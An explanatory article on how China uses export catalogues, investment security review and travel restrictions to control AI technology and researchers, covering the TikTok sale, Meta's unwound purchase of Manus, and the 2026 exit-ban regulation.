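# Should China restrict exports of its AI technology and foreign travel by its leading AI researchers?

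## What can Chinese law stop from leaving the country, and how was it used over TikTok?

China's government limits which technologies Chinese companies may send abroad, and since 2020 those limits have covered some forms of artificial intelligence. It can also stop citizens from leaving the country, and news reports from 2025 onward describe officials limiting foreign travel by staff of leading AI companies. Supporters of using these powers on AI cite national security, the risk of misuse, and the technical lead China could lose if its best work went abroad. Opponents say that science depends on exchange, that foreign users have come to rely on Chinese models, and that people should be free to leave their own country. Outsiders can check the technology rules much more easily than the travel limits, because ministries publish the rules article by article, while most travel instructions become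 public only through unnamed sources.

Much of the argument depends on how foreign users get access to an AI model. A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has them can run it. With an open-weight model, the developer lets anyone download, run and adapt the weights. With API access, the weights stay with the provider, and customers use the model over the internet. An exit ban is an official order that stops a person from leaving China.

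### The export catalogue and the Export Control Law

Chinese export law consists of two systems. AI has so far fallen mainly under one of them, the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology keep this catalogue under the Foreign Trade Law, which the legislature last revised in December 2025. The current text, the NPC Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国对外贸易法* (2025), allows free trade in technology by default, but Article 18 lists twelve grounds for exceptions. The list starts with national security, later includes building up a particular domestic industry, and ends with a catch-all for other cases. MOFCOM can also temporarily restrict a technology that is not yet in the catalogue, with approval from the State Council, China's cabinet.

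The Export Control Law, in force since 1 December 2020, is a separate statute for military products, nuclear items and dual-use items, meaning civilian goods and technologies with military uses. Article 2 also covers technical data about those items, according to China Daily's *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020). The State Council added detailed dual-use rules in December 2024, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated them in *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2024). The catalogue dates back to China's entry into the World Trade Organization, when the government opened up technology trade and listed the exceptions, according to a translator's note in *《中国輸出禁止･輸出制限技術リスト》の調整、公布に関する公告* (2021) from CISTEC, a Japanese trade-security centre.

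The two systems also define "export" differently, as Cui Fan, a professor of trade law at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, explained in a 2025 essay that appears in English in Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert*. The catalogue covers only transfers across the border. The Export Control Law also covers giving a controlled technology to a foreigner inside China, which lawyers call a deemed export. So a Beijing laboratory that shows a restricted algorithm to its own French employee breaks no catalogue rule, but it would need a licence if the algorithm were on the dual-use list. China closed this gap for rare-earth technologies in October 2025 by adding them to the dual-use list, and Cui reported that officials had begun to study how to align the two systems more closely.

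### What counts as an export, and how a company gets a licence

Article 2 of the State Council's technology import and export regulations, *中华人民共和国技术进出口管理条例* (2020), defines a technology export as a transfer from inside China to outside it through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation. This includes selling or licensing a patent, passing on trade secrets and providing technical services, even if the Chinese owner keeps ownership of the technology. Under outbound investment rules in force since 1 July 2026, a company that puts technology into a foreign venture in return for shares must also follow the catalogue, according to the law firm Zhong Lun's *China's Export Control Landscape in the First Half of 2026* (2026). The definition's inclusion of investment later became relevant to Meta's attempt to buy the AI company Manus.

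Letting foreign customers query an AI model that runs in China, through an API, does not count as exporting restricted technology. When MOFCOM proposed in October 2026 to add advanced AI models to the catalogue, its spokesperson explained in *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) that the core test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. Installing such a model on a foreign customer's computers meets that test.

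A prohibited technology may not leave at all. A restricted technology may leave with a licence. Anything off the catalogue is free to go, unless another law controls it, though the exporter has to register the contract. The licensing procedure dates from 2009, so it was already in force when the TikTok dispute began. Under MOFCOM's *禁止出口限制出口技术管理办法* (2009), it runs as follows:

1. The exporter applies to the commerce department of its province. A technology that is also a state secret has to clear a secrecy review beforehand.
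2. The commerce department reviews the trade side and passes the file to the province's science department, where experts review the technology. The decision is due within 30 working days.
3. If the department approves, it issues a letter of intent, valid for three years. Only then may the exporter hold substantive negotiations with a foreign party or make a binding commitment.
4. The exporter signs a contract and submits it with a list of the technical documents that will go abroad. The department checks that the contract is genuine and decides on the licence within 15 working days.
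5. The contract takes effect on the day the department issues the licence. If the exporter later wants to change what it is exporting, it has to go through the procedure again.

The letter of intent is unusual because the seller needs official consent before serious talks can start. In an ordinary merger, the parties agree terms before they go to the regulators.

The criteria give officials wide discretion because reviewers consider whether an export fits China's foreign-trade, industrial and science policies, as well as whether it endangers national security. A department could therefore refuse a sale that poses no security threat. The exporter can ask for an administrative review or sue. An exporter that goes ahead without a licence risks prosecution or, in less serious cases, a fine of up to five times its illegal gains. MLex's *China links export-control violations to exit-ban risk* (2026)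 reported that, since the summer of 2026, new State Council regulations have also allowed exit bans on individuals for technology-transfer violations that may endanger industrial or technological security.

### TikTok and the revision of August 2020

In August 2020 President Donald Trump issued two orders against TikTok, the short-video app owned by the Beijing company ByteDance. The order of 14 August gave ByteDance 90 days to sell the US business. American lawmakers argued that Beijing could force ByteDance to hand over data on millions of US users. ByteDance replied that Chinese law did not apply to TikTok because it operated offshore. By the end of the month, according to Caixin's *China Fights Back With Potential Spoiler for U.S. TikTok Takeover* (2020), the company was in talks with at least two groups, one made up of Microsoft and Walmart and the other led by Oracle.

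On 28 August the two Chinese ministries revised the catalogue for the first time since 2008, with immediate effect. The law firm Baker McKenzie counted 23 new restricted categories, 21 modified ones and nine deletions in its *China Amends Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*. Many of the changes were unrelated to apps and covered areas such as breeding techniques, lasers and space technology.

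China added the wording that affected TikTok to an existing catalog entry on information processing. CSET's *Revisions to the Content of the Catalog of Prohibited or Restricted Technology* (2020) gives it as "Personalized recommendation technology based on data analysis", with no performance threshold or list of components. Another addition restricted AI "interactive interface technology", with examples including speech recognition and microphone arrays. The addition on recommendation mattered more for TikTok because the app's appeal rests on software that picks the next video to suit each user. The text does not mention ByteDance, but the phrase is broad enough to cover the recommendation software of almost any Chinese internet company.

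The next day Xinhua, the state news agency, published an interview with Cui Fan, a professor. Cui said that both additions might cover ByteDance's technology, and advised the company to consider whether it needed to suspend "substantive negotiations", a phrase from the 2009 licensing rules. CSET's translator took the interview as a sign that the leadership was moving towards blocking the sale. The translator added that using a professor rather than an official suggested Beijing had not made a final decision and wanted to be able to deny having made one. The US legal publication Lawfare attributed the warning about sales talks to a government official, which would have made it much firmer, but Caixin and DW's *New law could give China control of TikTok sale* both attribute it to Cui. TechNode's *Bytedance to obey China tech export rule as Tiktok sale nears* (2020) reported on 31 August that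 ByteDance had promised to follow the rules.

The sale of an American business could count as a Chinese export because, Cui reasoned, TikTok abroad depended on technology ByteDance had developed in China. A new owner would need the code, or the right to use it, along with continuing technical services, and supplying any of these from China is a transfer across the border. ByteDance's point about operating offshore does not rebut this, because the technology's origin is what matters. By the same logic, a buyer that took only the brand and the user accounts, and wrote its own recommendation software, would not have needed a Chinese licence. Code already on foreign servers before 28 August is a harder case, because those copies would not have had to cross the border again, though every later update from China would.

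The procedure also left ByteDance less time to meet Trump's deadline. Thirty working days is six weeks, nearly half of the 90 days, and ByteDance could not lawfully negotiate the transfer of restricted technology while it waited.

### How the dispute ended

No sale went through. US courts blocked the accompanying ban on the app, and President Joe Biden revoked the ban order in June 2021. Congress then wrote the demand for a sale into the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which Biden signed on 24 April 2024. If ByteDance did not divest TikTok's US business by 19 January 2025, the Act barred app stores and hosting companies from carrying the app. A valid divestiture also had to end cooperation with ByteDance on the recommendation algorithm, which Chinese law already barred the company from exporting without a licence. The Supreme Court upheld the Act on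 17 January 2025. Trump returned to office three days later and repeatedly postponed enforcement.

In the end, the two governments negotiated over TikTok themselves. According to Cui's essay, they reportedly reached a basic framework agreement on TikTok, investment barriers and wider economic cooperation at trade talks in Madrid on 14 and 15 September 2025. Chinese officials said afterwards that the agreement included licensing the algorithm, and that their government would review the technology export under Chinese law.

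TikTok announced the resulting US joint venture on 22 January 2026. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX each took 15 per cent. ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent, just under the 20 per cent at which the Act treats a company as foreign-controlled. The joint venture is to retrain the recommendation algorithm on American users' data and keep it in Oracle's US cloud. If the deal follows what Chinese officials described in Madrid, ByteDance licensed the algorithm and did not sell it. The announcement did not include the full licence terms, so it is hard to judge how fully the venture is separated from ByteDance.

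### Protecting a technology or holding a veto

MOFCOM described the 2020 revision as routine. The ministry said that the list targeted no specific company and pointed out that it had been consulting on changes since July 2018, two years before Trump's orders (Zhong, 2020, *No bias in tech export curbs*). The rest of the catalogue gives this account some support, since it has long covered know-how that China values for many different reasons, including how to make Xuan paper for calligraphy. Software that had helped make ByteDance the world's most valuable start-up would be a natural addition. Still, the 2018 date does not show when officials drafted the entry on recommendation technology or explain why they published it two weeks after the order to sell.

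Lawfare published the less innocent reading at the time, that the rules cemented Beijing's authority to approve technology sales. The outcome fits that reading better. If Beijing had wanted to keep the algorithm out of American hands, MOFCOM had ample grounds to refuse. Instead, Beijing accepted a licence once the question became part of a larger trade negotiation.

China's veto over the TikTok deal was real, but it appears to have gained Beijing little by itself. According to Cui's chronology, Washington put 23 Chinese companies on its export blacklist on 12 September 2025, just before the Madrid talks, and another 11 on 16 September, the day after the talks ended. On 29 September it extended the restrictions to any company at least half-owned by firms already on the list. Washington suspended that ownership rule in November, but as part of a truce in which China suspended its new rare-earth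 controls.

The listing also gave the technology some protection. More than five years passed between the first order to sell and the joint venture, and a delay that long is valuable in a fast-moving field. ByteDance kept a stake in the American business and, according to the Chinese description of the deal, ownership of the algorithm.

### How the list changes

The ministries revised the catalogue again in December 2023 and July 2025. Each entry's code begins with the year it was listed. In CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation of the December 2023 text, the entries with 2023 codes include a ban on exporting certain human gene-editing techniques. The July 2025 revision removed traditional Chinese building technology and added methods for making battery cathodes and extracting lithium. The introduction to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue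 of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025) treats the battery additions as a sign that China is confident it leads the world in the field.

The AI wording changed too, and since the July 2025 amendments did not touch it, the current version must date from 2023 at the latest. The entry on AI interfaces was narrowed to technology specialised for Chinese and for China's minority languages. The entry on recommendation was only a phrase in 2020 and now lists components, including software that learns a user's preferences and large-scale real-time computing to support the algorithms. Both entries remained restricted rather than prohibited. None of the 23 prohibited entries in the July 2025 catalogue concerned AI, but that would change under the draft in MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026).

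## Why did China stop Meta from buying Manus, and what did that achieve?

The American company Meta bought the AI start-up Manus in December 2025. Nothing in China's export catalogue clearly covered Manus's software, and Manus had already moved its headquarters from China to Singapore. In April 2026 China's government nevertheless ordered the companies to undo the sale, using a separate power to review foreign investment for national security. By September Manus was independent again. The government gave no reasons in its order, so the public arguments for it come from state media, government researchers and lawyers.

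### Manus moves to Singapore

Xiao Hong founded Butterfly Effect, the company behind Manus, in 2022 and ran it from offices in Beijing and Wuhan. On 6 March 2025, the company launched Manus, an AI agent, meaning software that carries out a task in many steps. To screen job applications, for example, Manus splits the work into parts, passes them to large language models, and uses a computer in the cloud to browse websites and write code.

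Butterfly Effect built Manus on other companies' models. Ji Yichao, its chief scientist, said soon after the launch that Manus used Claude, from the American company Anthropic, and modified versions of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so Butterfly Effect aimed the product at customers in North America, Japan and South Korea.

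In April 2025 the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in Manus that reportedly valued it at about $500 million. The US Treasury then began examining whether Benchmark should have notified it under new rules on American investment in Chinese AI. Benchmark's lawyers had concluded that the rules did not apply, partly because Manus did not train its own foundation models. Manus's founders had turned down money from several Chinese local governments because they feared such ties would hurt them in Western markets.

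That summer they moved the headquarters to Singapore. About 40 of the company's roughly 120 employees in China, all core technical staff, moved too, and the company laid off most of the others. It also blocked users in mainland China and dropped a planned Chinese version. By December it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco and more than $100 million in annual recurring revenue, according to a timeline by a Chinese disputes lawyer in the legal publication Chambers.

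### The sale, the review and the order

Manus announced on 29 December 2025 that it was joining Meta. Neither company disclosed the price, which most press reports put at $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta promised Manus would have no remaining Chinese ownership and would end its operations in China.

On 8 January 2026, China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) said it would assess Meta's purchase of Manus against the rules on export control, technology trade and overseas investment, China Daily reported. Cui Fan, the professor whose warning had unsettled the TikTok sale in 2020, had already used his blog to call for an investigation, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM responds to Meta-Manus deal*.

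In March the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, summoned Xiao and Ji from Singapore to a meeting in Beijing. Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) cites a Financial Times report, based on three unnamed people, that officials questioned them about foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave China. Reuters' *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country* (2026) adds that they could still travel inside the country. The Wall Street Journal described the instruction as guidance, which is weaker than a formal exit ban, and MOFCOM said it was not aware of the matter. Both newspapers reported that officials kept the founders in China, but no published document shows under what authority.

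On 27 April, an office under the NDRC issued a public, one-sentence decision prohibiting foreign investment in what Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) calls in English the "Manus acquisition project". The office also told the parties to cancel the deal. The decision did not name Meta, which said the purchase had complied with the law. The law firm O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) called the order the first time China had used these rules to undo a completed deal.

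### How far the companies have undone the deal

Meta cut Manus and its staff off from its internal data systems at the start of June, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). Meta also told its own employees to stop using Manus, while Manus's founders sought $1 billion to buy the company back, according to Stan's *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (2026).

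On 11 August Manus told users that it would become independent again and would delete data that some of them had created since 29 December, the day it announced the sale. Those users had until 23 August to back up the data, which they could restore afterwards. Manus attributed the deletion to unspecified regulatory requirements in certain parts of the world, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026).

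Manus resumed independent operation on 1 September under Xiao, Ji and their co-founder Zhang Tao. Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026) cites market sources as saying that earlier shareholders, including the Chinese internet company Tencent and the investment firms ZhenFund and HSG, had bought the shares from Meta for $2 billion.

If that account is right, the parties have reversed the change of ownership, but they cannot undo whatever Meta's engineers learned from Manus employees. Quartz (2026) reported that those employees were working inside Meta's Singapore office when the order came. The order also did not bring the business back to China, since Manus still runs from Singapore and serves users worldwide.

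### Why officials used the investment rules

Most of the powers that MOFCOM mentioned in January fitted the case poorly. The lawyer writing in Chambers found no public evidence that Manus's technology fell under the catalogue's narrow entry on AI interfaces. The overseas investment rules would apply if the Beijing company had put money or intellectual property into the Singapore one, and the data rules would apply if Manus had sent important data or Chinese users' personal information abroad.

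Even a proven breach of the export or data rules might not have stopped the sale, because, as O'Melveny pointed out, those rules do not let officials reverse a change of ownership. Competition law does, but the market regulator would have needed evidence of harm to competition and would have had to publish its reasoning.

The foreign investment security review had neither drawback. Under measures in force since January 2021, a foreign investor must file before it takes "actual control" of a Chinese business in fields such as key technologies or important information technology. Control can mean owning more than half the shares, or having material influence over business decisions, staff, finance or technology. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou 2026), by Kenneth Zhou, a lawyer at the Beijing firm JunHe, describes a review in three stages of 15, 30 and 60 working days, after which officials clear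 the deal, attach conditions or prohibit it. They can also review a deal that nobody filed and order the parties to undo it. Geopolitechs' *China's Quasi-Official Readout on the Manus Case* translates a commentary from an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. In it, a Chinese lawyer said that Meta and Manus should have filed, and the commentary added that neither had.

The Foreign Investment Law probably applied even though an American company had bought a Singaporean one, because the law covers investment in China made "directly or indirectly" and the order concerned the Manus "project" rather than the shares of a particular company. Engineers at a Beijing company had built the early version, and Xiao still owned 28 per cent of that company in early 2025. CGTN (2026), the international arm of the state broadcaster, argued that the founders had moved people and technology out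 in stages until only a shell remained in China. On this view, the move and the later sale were one transaction, so the sale needed a review even though the earlier transfers were between companies the founder controlled.

That reasoning is plausible for a company that left China six months before its sale. But a founder who left five years ago, or who employs only a few engineers in Shanghai, cannot tell from the order whether a sale would need Beijing's approval. American officials did not treat ByteDance's place of registration as decisive in the TikTok case either, but ByteDance could go to court, where judges had to give their reasons, whereas Chinese law makes a security review decision final.

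The founders' presence in China probably helped with enforcement too. Chinese officials have little direct power over a share register in Singapore, but Meta needed the consent and cooperation of the two founders, and officials had considerable power over them.

### Did Manus have technology worth guarding?

Supporters of the order point out that Chinese engineers designed Manus in China. Zhou argues that its value lies in the algorithms and the system for coordinating several models, which those engineers largely developed there. The lawyer writing in Chambers added that if large American companies can buy promising Chinese start-ups just as they succeed, China supplies the cheap engineering talent and infrastructure while its rivals benefit.

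The technology journalist Song Sihang took nearly the opposite view of the product. *Manus独立了，却错过了Agent窗口期* (宋思杭, 2026) describes Manus as a skilful combination of outside models and open-source tools, with a framework that competitors could copy fairly easily. Its main asset was that users thought of it first when they wanted an agent. By August 2026 the large model developers had built agents into their own products, and Song concluded that Manus had missed its chance.

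Song's account weakens the claim that the sale would have given Meta a critical technology, because Manus's most capable component, Claude, was already American. It weakens the argument about talent less, because a team that can build a popular agent quickly may build another. But most of that team had moved to Singapore before Meta's offer, and the published order does not forbid Meta from hiring its members individually.

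The order may also have hurt Manus, the company China was trying to keep. Manus spent eight months tied to a buyer it had to leave, while competitors were releasing similar products. The reported $2 billion buy-back does not show whether Manus lost value, because the price matches the lower press estimates of what Meta had paid and may just have been a refund. Revenue and user numbers for 2026 would be better evidence.

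### Will other start-ups stay, or leave sooner?

Many Chinese commentators worried more that other companies would copy Manus. Zhou Mi, a researcher at an academy under China's Ministry of Commerce, told CCTV that if the government let the sale stand, more companies might develop a product in China, move it abroad and sell it. He also called the case relatively rare. Hundreds of Chinese companies have moved to Singapore, according to the Financial Times' *Will Chinese companies still move to Singapore after Manus crackdown?*, but far fewer have then been sold to an American technology giant. Asia Times reports that Beijing says it still supports expansion abroad as long as companies do not use a Singapore address to avoid its rules.

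The order made it riskier to start an AI company in China and later move it abroad to sell to a foreign buyer. Predictions about what founders will do instead conflict. Duncan Clark, an early adviser to Alibaba, said founders would now know that "if you start in China, you stay in China", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal*. Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, told the Financial Times that start-ups wanting to avoid attention would have to leave before they became visible or successful.

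The order keeps companies in China if Clark is right, but if Hendrichs is right, China loses them before they have hired many engineers or paid much tax, which would be worse for Beijing than an occasional sale like Manus's. Hendrichs's prediction seems more likely for founders who already depend on American models and foreign customers, since the order did not remove their reasons to leave. Founders who need a large Chinese engineering team are less free to leave. Both men spoke within weeks of the order, and neither pointed to a start-up that had already changed its plans.

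Singapore's investment figures may eventually help show whether the order deterred Chinese companies from moving there. Chinese companies accounted for just over half of business spending on operations in Singapore in 2025, up from 15 per cent a year earlier, according to the Financial Times. Those figures predate the order, so a fall in 2026 would be consistent with deterrence, although they cover many industries besides AI. The fashion retailer Shein backed away from trying to shed its Chinese identity, but it did so under separate pressure from Chinese regulators, whose approval it needed to list shares overseas.

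### Foreign investors have other reasons to hesitate

Venture investors make much of their money when a large company buys a start-up they have backed. Benchmark invested in Manus at a reported $500 million valuation, and within eight months Meta agreed to pay at least four times that. The order showed investors that Beijing could cancel such a sale even after it had closed. Zhou warned them not to assume that a lucrative sale to a foreign buyer would still be possible. O'Melveny, which advises on these deals, predicted that the order would discourage foreign purchases of AI companies with Chinese origins.

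That prediction is reasonable, but it would be hard to blame any fall in American investment on the Manus order alone. US rules had already made it harder to invest in Chinese AI, and the US government began objecting to Benchmark's stake almost a year before Beijing's order. Geopolitechs described the official American response to the order as strikingly muted and suggested that the US government had also been uneasy about the deal.

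China has added other obstacles. Its securities regulator tightened control of "red chip" structures, in which an offshore company lists the shares of a business run from China, according to *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026), by the law firm Withers. The outbound investment rules of July 2026 now apply, and since October companies have had to register some transfers of control over AI technology. A founder who tried to repeat Manus's move today would face these rules before finding a buyer.

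## Should leading AI researchers need permission to travel abroad?

An engineer who has helped train a leading AI model can take much of the knowledge behind it to a foreign employer without selling a company or sending a file. Rules on technology and investment do little to prevent this, and China's government seems to be controlling travel as well. News organisations have reported since 2025 that officials and employers restrict foreign trips by some AI staff. Since 15 September 2026, a published regulation has also let ministries issue exit bans, but only against people who have broken technology export rules. The reported restrictions apply to staff who have not been accused of any wrongdoing.

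### Warnings and held passports in 2025

At the end of February 2025 the Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travel to the United States. The authorities advised against these trips but did not ban them. Nover (2025) wrote that the warnings came from officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang, the province where Alibaba and the AI developer DeepSeek are based. Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US* reported that people who went anyway had to give a detailed account of their contacts when they returned. Taipei Times (2025) reported that neither the White House nor China's State Council Information Office immediately responded to requests for comment.

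In March the technology publication The Information reported stricter travel limits at DeepSeek, whose open-weight model R1 had drawn worldwide attention that January. High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, was holding the passports of key employees, especially in research and development, so that they could not leave China without approval, according to NDTV's *DeepSeek Asks Staff Not To Leave China, Takes Away Passports*. *DeepSeek engineers have handed in their China passports* notes that The Information relied on three anonymous sources. DeepSeek had about 130 employees at the time, but it was unclear how many were affected or whether the order came from managers or the government, according to The Decoder's *China's Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*.

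The legal force of that order depends on who gave it. Border officers enforce an official exit ban. An employer that keeps its staff's passports has no power to stop them at the border, and China's Passport Law forbids anyone to withhold a passport illegally. In principle, an engineer could demand the passport back, though probably at some risk to their job.

### Approval before each trip in 2026

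On 26 May 2026 Bloomberg reported that Chinese government agencies had begun restricting overseas travel by people at private companies who did advanced AI work that the agencies considered them strategically important for. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) gives Alibaba and DeepSeek as examples of these companies and says that those affected need approval from "relevant authorities" before any trip overseas. The restrictions reportedly covered start-up founders and researchers as well as executives, though heise online's *China expands travel restrictions for AI talent* adds that it was unknown how widely they applied in the industry. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to Ghosh's *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (2026).

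*中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한* (정, 2026) notes that China has long required university researchers, nuclear scientists and employees of state-owned companies to get approval to travel abroad. Extending this requirement to private companies is new, and it matters because many of China's best AI engineers built their careers at such companies.

Bloomberg reported on 28 September that China had extended the approval requirement again, to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips. According to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk (2026), Bloomberg cautioned that this was not a blanket travel ban and that it was unclear whether the same rule applied to every restricted person's family. The Ukrainian site Internetua wrote that, according to two of Bloomberg's sources, agencies had already told several specialists to get approval for their relatives' trips, and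 officials planned to add more people over time.

Dozens of outlets have carried these stories, but most repeat a single report by the Journal, The Information or Bloomberg. Still, those three newsrooms describe similar controls over 19 months, and the Financial Times separately reported the travel limits on Manus's founders. Some private-sector AI staff therefore probably need permission to travel. How many need it, how often it is refused and on what criteria are unknown, because the government has not published a list of those covered or an application procedure.

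The legal basis is also unclear. Chinese secrecy law already requires people in posts with access to state secrets to get approval before going abroad, which could cover an engineer whose employer does classified work. Article 12 of the National People's Congress' *Exit-Entry Administration Law of the People's Republic of China* (2012) lets central government departments bar a citizen from leaving if they may endanger national security and interests. Either power might support restricting a particular researcher, but it is much harder to see how either would cover a researcher's child.

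### The exit rules of September 2026

Premier Li Qiang signed the new regulation, State Council Order No. 841, and the government published it on 31 July. Its stated aims include protecting travellers' lawful rights, national security and "development interests", according to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026). Most of its 19 articles deal with matters such as false visa papers, travel warnings and immigration agents.

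Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives the regulation's Chinese text with a translation. One sentence in Article 4 affects AI. It allows MOFCOM or another relevant central department to forbid a Chinese citizen to leave the country if that person violates rules on export control, technology import and export or similar matters, and the violation may endanger China's industrial or technological security. The immigration authorities then enforce the decision at the border. Provincial governments can issue bans for crimes committed abroad, but Article 4 gives them no role in technology cases.

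The Chinese sentence requires both a violation and a possible danger to security, so the power is narrower than some news reports made it sound. Asia Times (2026) listed people who break the rules and people who may endanger security as separate groups, and AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) opened with bans on those "deemed to endanger" industrial or technological security. Song and Guan (2026), writing for the law firm Han Kun, conclude that officials may not bar someone from leaving solely because of their occupation or employer, and that the regulation creates no new general system of exit approval.

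The text still gives officials considerable discretion, because the danger need only be possible and the list of relevant rules is open-ended. Article 4 also allows bans of six months to three years for passport fraud and illegal border crossing, but only after the person has served administrative detention. The technology provision requires no earlier penalty or conviction and sets no maximum length. A department could therefore decide on its own that an engineer had broken the export rules and keep that engineer in China indefinitely.

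The power will also grow whenever the ministries add to the export catalogue. The July 2025 catalogue had only narrow AI entries, so an engineer who explained to a foreign company how to train a large language model would probably not have breached its controls. If the ministries list advanced models, the same conversation could become an unlicensed export. Song and Guan already advise companies to check whether conversations or remote access could transfer controlled technology, and suggest particular care when a core team relocates or an employee joins a foreign competitor.

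Under Article 6, the department that orders a ban must tell the person in writing the facts, reasons and legal basis for it, and how to challenge it. The department may withhold this notice if giving it could affect national security or a criminal investigation. Technology cases will often fall under this exception, so an engineer may learn of the ban only at the airport.

Article 6 does not name an appeal body, so China's general administrative law applies. An engineer banned from travelling can ask for reconsideration, but a central ministry reviews its own decisions. The engineer can then either sue or ask the State Council for a ruling, which is final. This is more recourse than Meta had over Manus. In practice, someone who was never told the reasons for a ban would struggle to contest them.

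It is too early to know how officials will use the provision. As of 6 November, the Japanese company TIMEWELL (2026) had found neither implementing rules nor a reported case. The regulation still worried people. In *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026), a Beijing resident described social media full of warnings about 15 September. The Japanese news agency Kyodo, carried by the Thai site RYT9, reported concern among foreign companies that employ Chinese engineers.

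### Can travel controls keep know-how in China?

Much of what a leading AI developer knows never appears in a paper. Its engineers remember which training runs failed, which data helped, and how they kept thousands of chips working together. A competitor could save months by hiring one of them, and requiring licences to export files would not prevent that. The consultancy Trivium saw the exit rules as a sign of how serious China is about preventing such transfers, according to the Associated Press's *China to enforce exit bans to protect national security* (2026).

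This argument justifies limits on emigration much better than limits on short trips. An engineer can pass on a secret by video call from Hangzhou, but helping a foreign laboratory through a year of training runs is far easier in person. A week at a conference carries some risk, since people talk carelessly over dinner and a border officer may search a laptop. Companies can reduce that risk by giving staff devices that hold no sensitive data and clear instructions on what they may discuss. DeepSeek and Alibaba also publish much of their technical work and release model weights, which makes it harder to argue that all contact with foreigners is dangerous.

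Requiring approval for every trip will also lead some researchers to stop accepting conference invitations if approval takes weeks or the outcome is unpredictable. They will then miss chances to hear about unpublished results and failed experiments, and to meet people they may later work with. This loss is easy to overlook because records of refusals won't include trips that researchers never asked to take.

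AI safety work could suffer in particular, because developers in different countries need to compare how they test for dangerous capabilities and what went wrong. The new restrictions matter more for these exchanges than the old ones on academics did, since company staff know the most about how the strongest Chinese models behave. The Journal reported that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, turned down an invitation to the Paris AI summit in February 2025, although it did not establish that officials had told him to. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together Chinese and Western scientists, have been held in Venice and Shanghai. Meeting in China would avoid the need for Chinese researchers to get permission to leave, but foreign researchers would have to be able and willing to go there.

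### Recruitment, and what two studies found

China also has reason to worry that foreign companies will hire its best AI researchers. Two American studies from 2025 give some idea of how these researchers move.

Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, traced the careers of the people who wrote DeepSeek's five main papers. They found affiliation records for 201 authors, more than half of whom had studied and worked only at Chinese institutions. Nearly a quarter had spent time at American institutions, and most of those had returned to China.

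Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace followed a different group: 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American universities or companies in 2019 and had papers at that year's NeurIPS, a major AI conference. By 2025, 87 of them were still at American institutions.

The studies suggest that China can train excellent AI researchers at home, and that those who settle in the United States tend to stay. Supporters of travel controls can cite Carnegie's figure as evidence that each departure may be permanent. Opponents can reply that DeepSeek put together its team before the reported restrictions, and that some members brought back experience from the United States.

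Neither study can show what a travel ban does. Zegart and Johnston looked at people who wrote papers for DeepSeek, so their sample leaves out anyone who left China for good. Their affiliation records also don't show conference trips, so an author who "never left" in the data may have travelled often. Sheehan and Zhuang started with people who had already moved to America, so their results don't show how many researchers in China want to do the same. Measuring the effect of the restrictions would require comparing restricted researchers with similar unrestricted ones, before and after the rules began. Nobody can make that comparison while the list of restricted people remains secret.

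The effect on younger researchers matters most. Bloomberg's September report raised the possibility that, as with start-ups after the Manus order, ambitious people may leave before the controls reach them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system keeps ten senior researchers a year who would have emigrated. If it also leads 200 graduates to start their careers abroad, and one in ten of them would have become a leading researcher, China loses twenty future leaders to keep ten current ones. With 50 such graduates instead of 200, it would lose only five. No published data show which case is closer to the truth.

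Travel controls keep senior researchers in China immediately, while the resulting loss of graduates might take five or ten years to show. An official who expects the AI race to be decided in the next few years could reasonably accept that trade, but it looks much worse to someone who expects the competition to last for decades.

### The fear of detention abroad

Chinese officials also feared that the United States might detain AI executives and use them as bargaining chips, according to the Journal. The precedent is the arrest of Meng Wanzhou, chief financial officer of the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei. Canadian police arrested her in Vancouver in December 2018 at the United States' request, on allegations that she had misled a bank about Huawei's business in Iran. She returned to China in September 2021 after reaching an agreement with American prosecutors.

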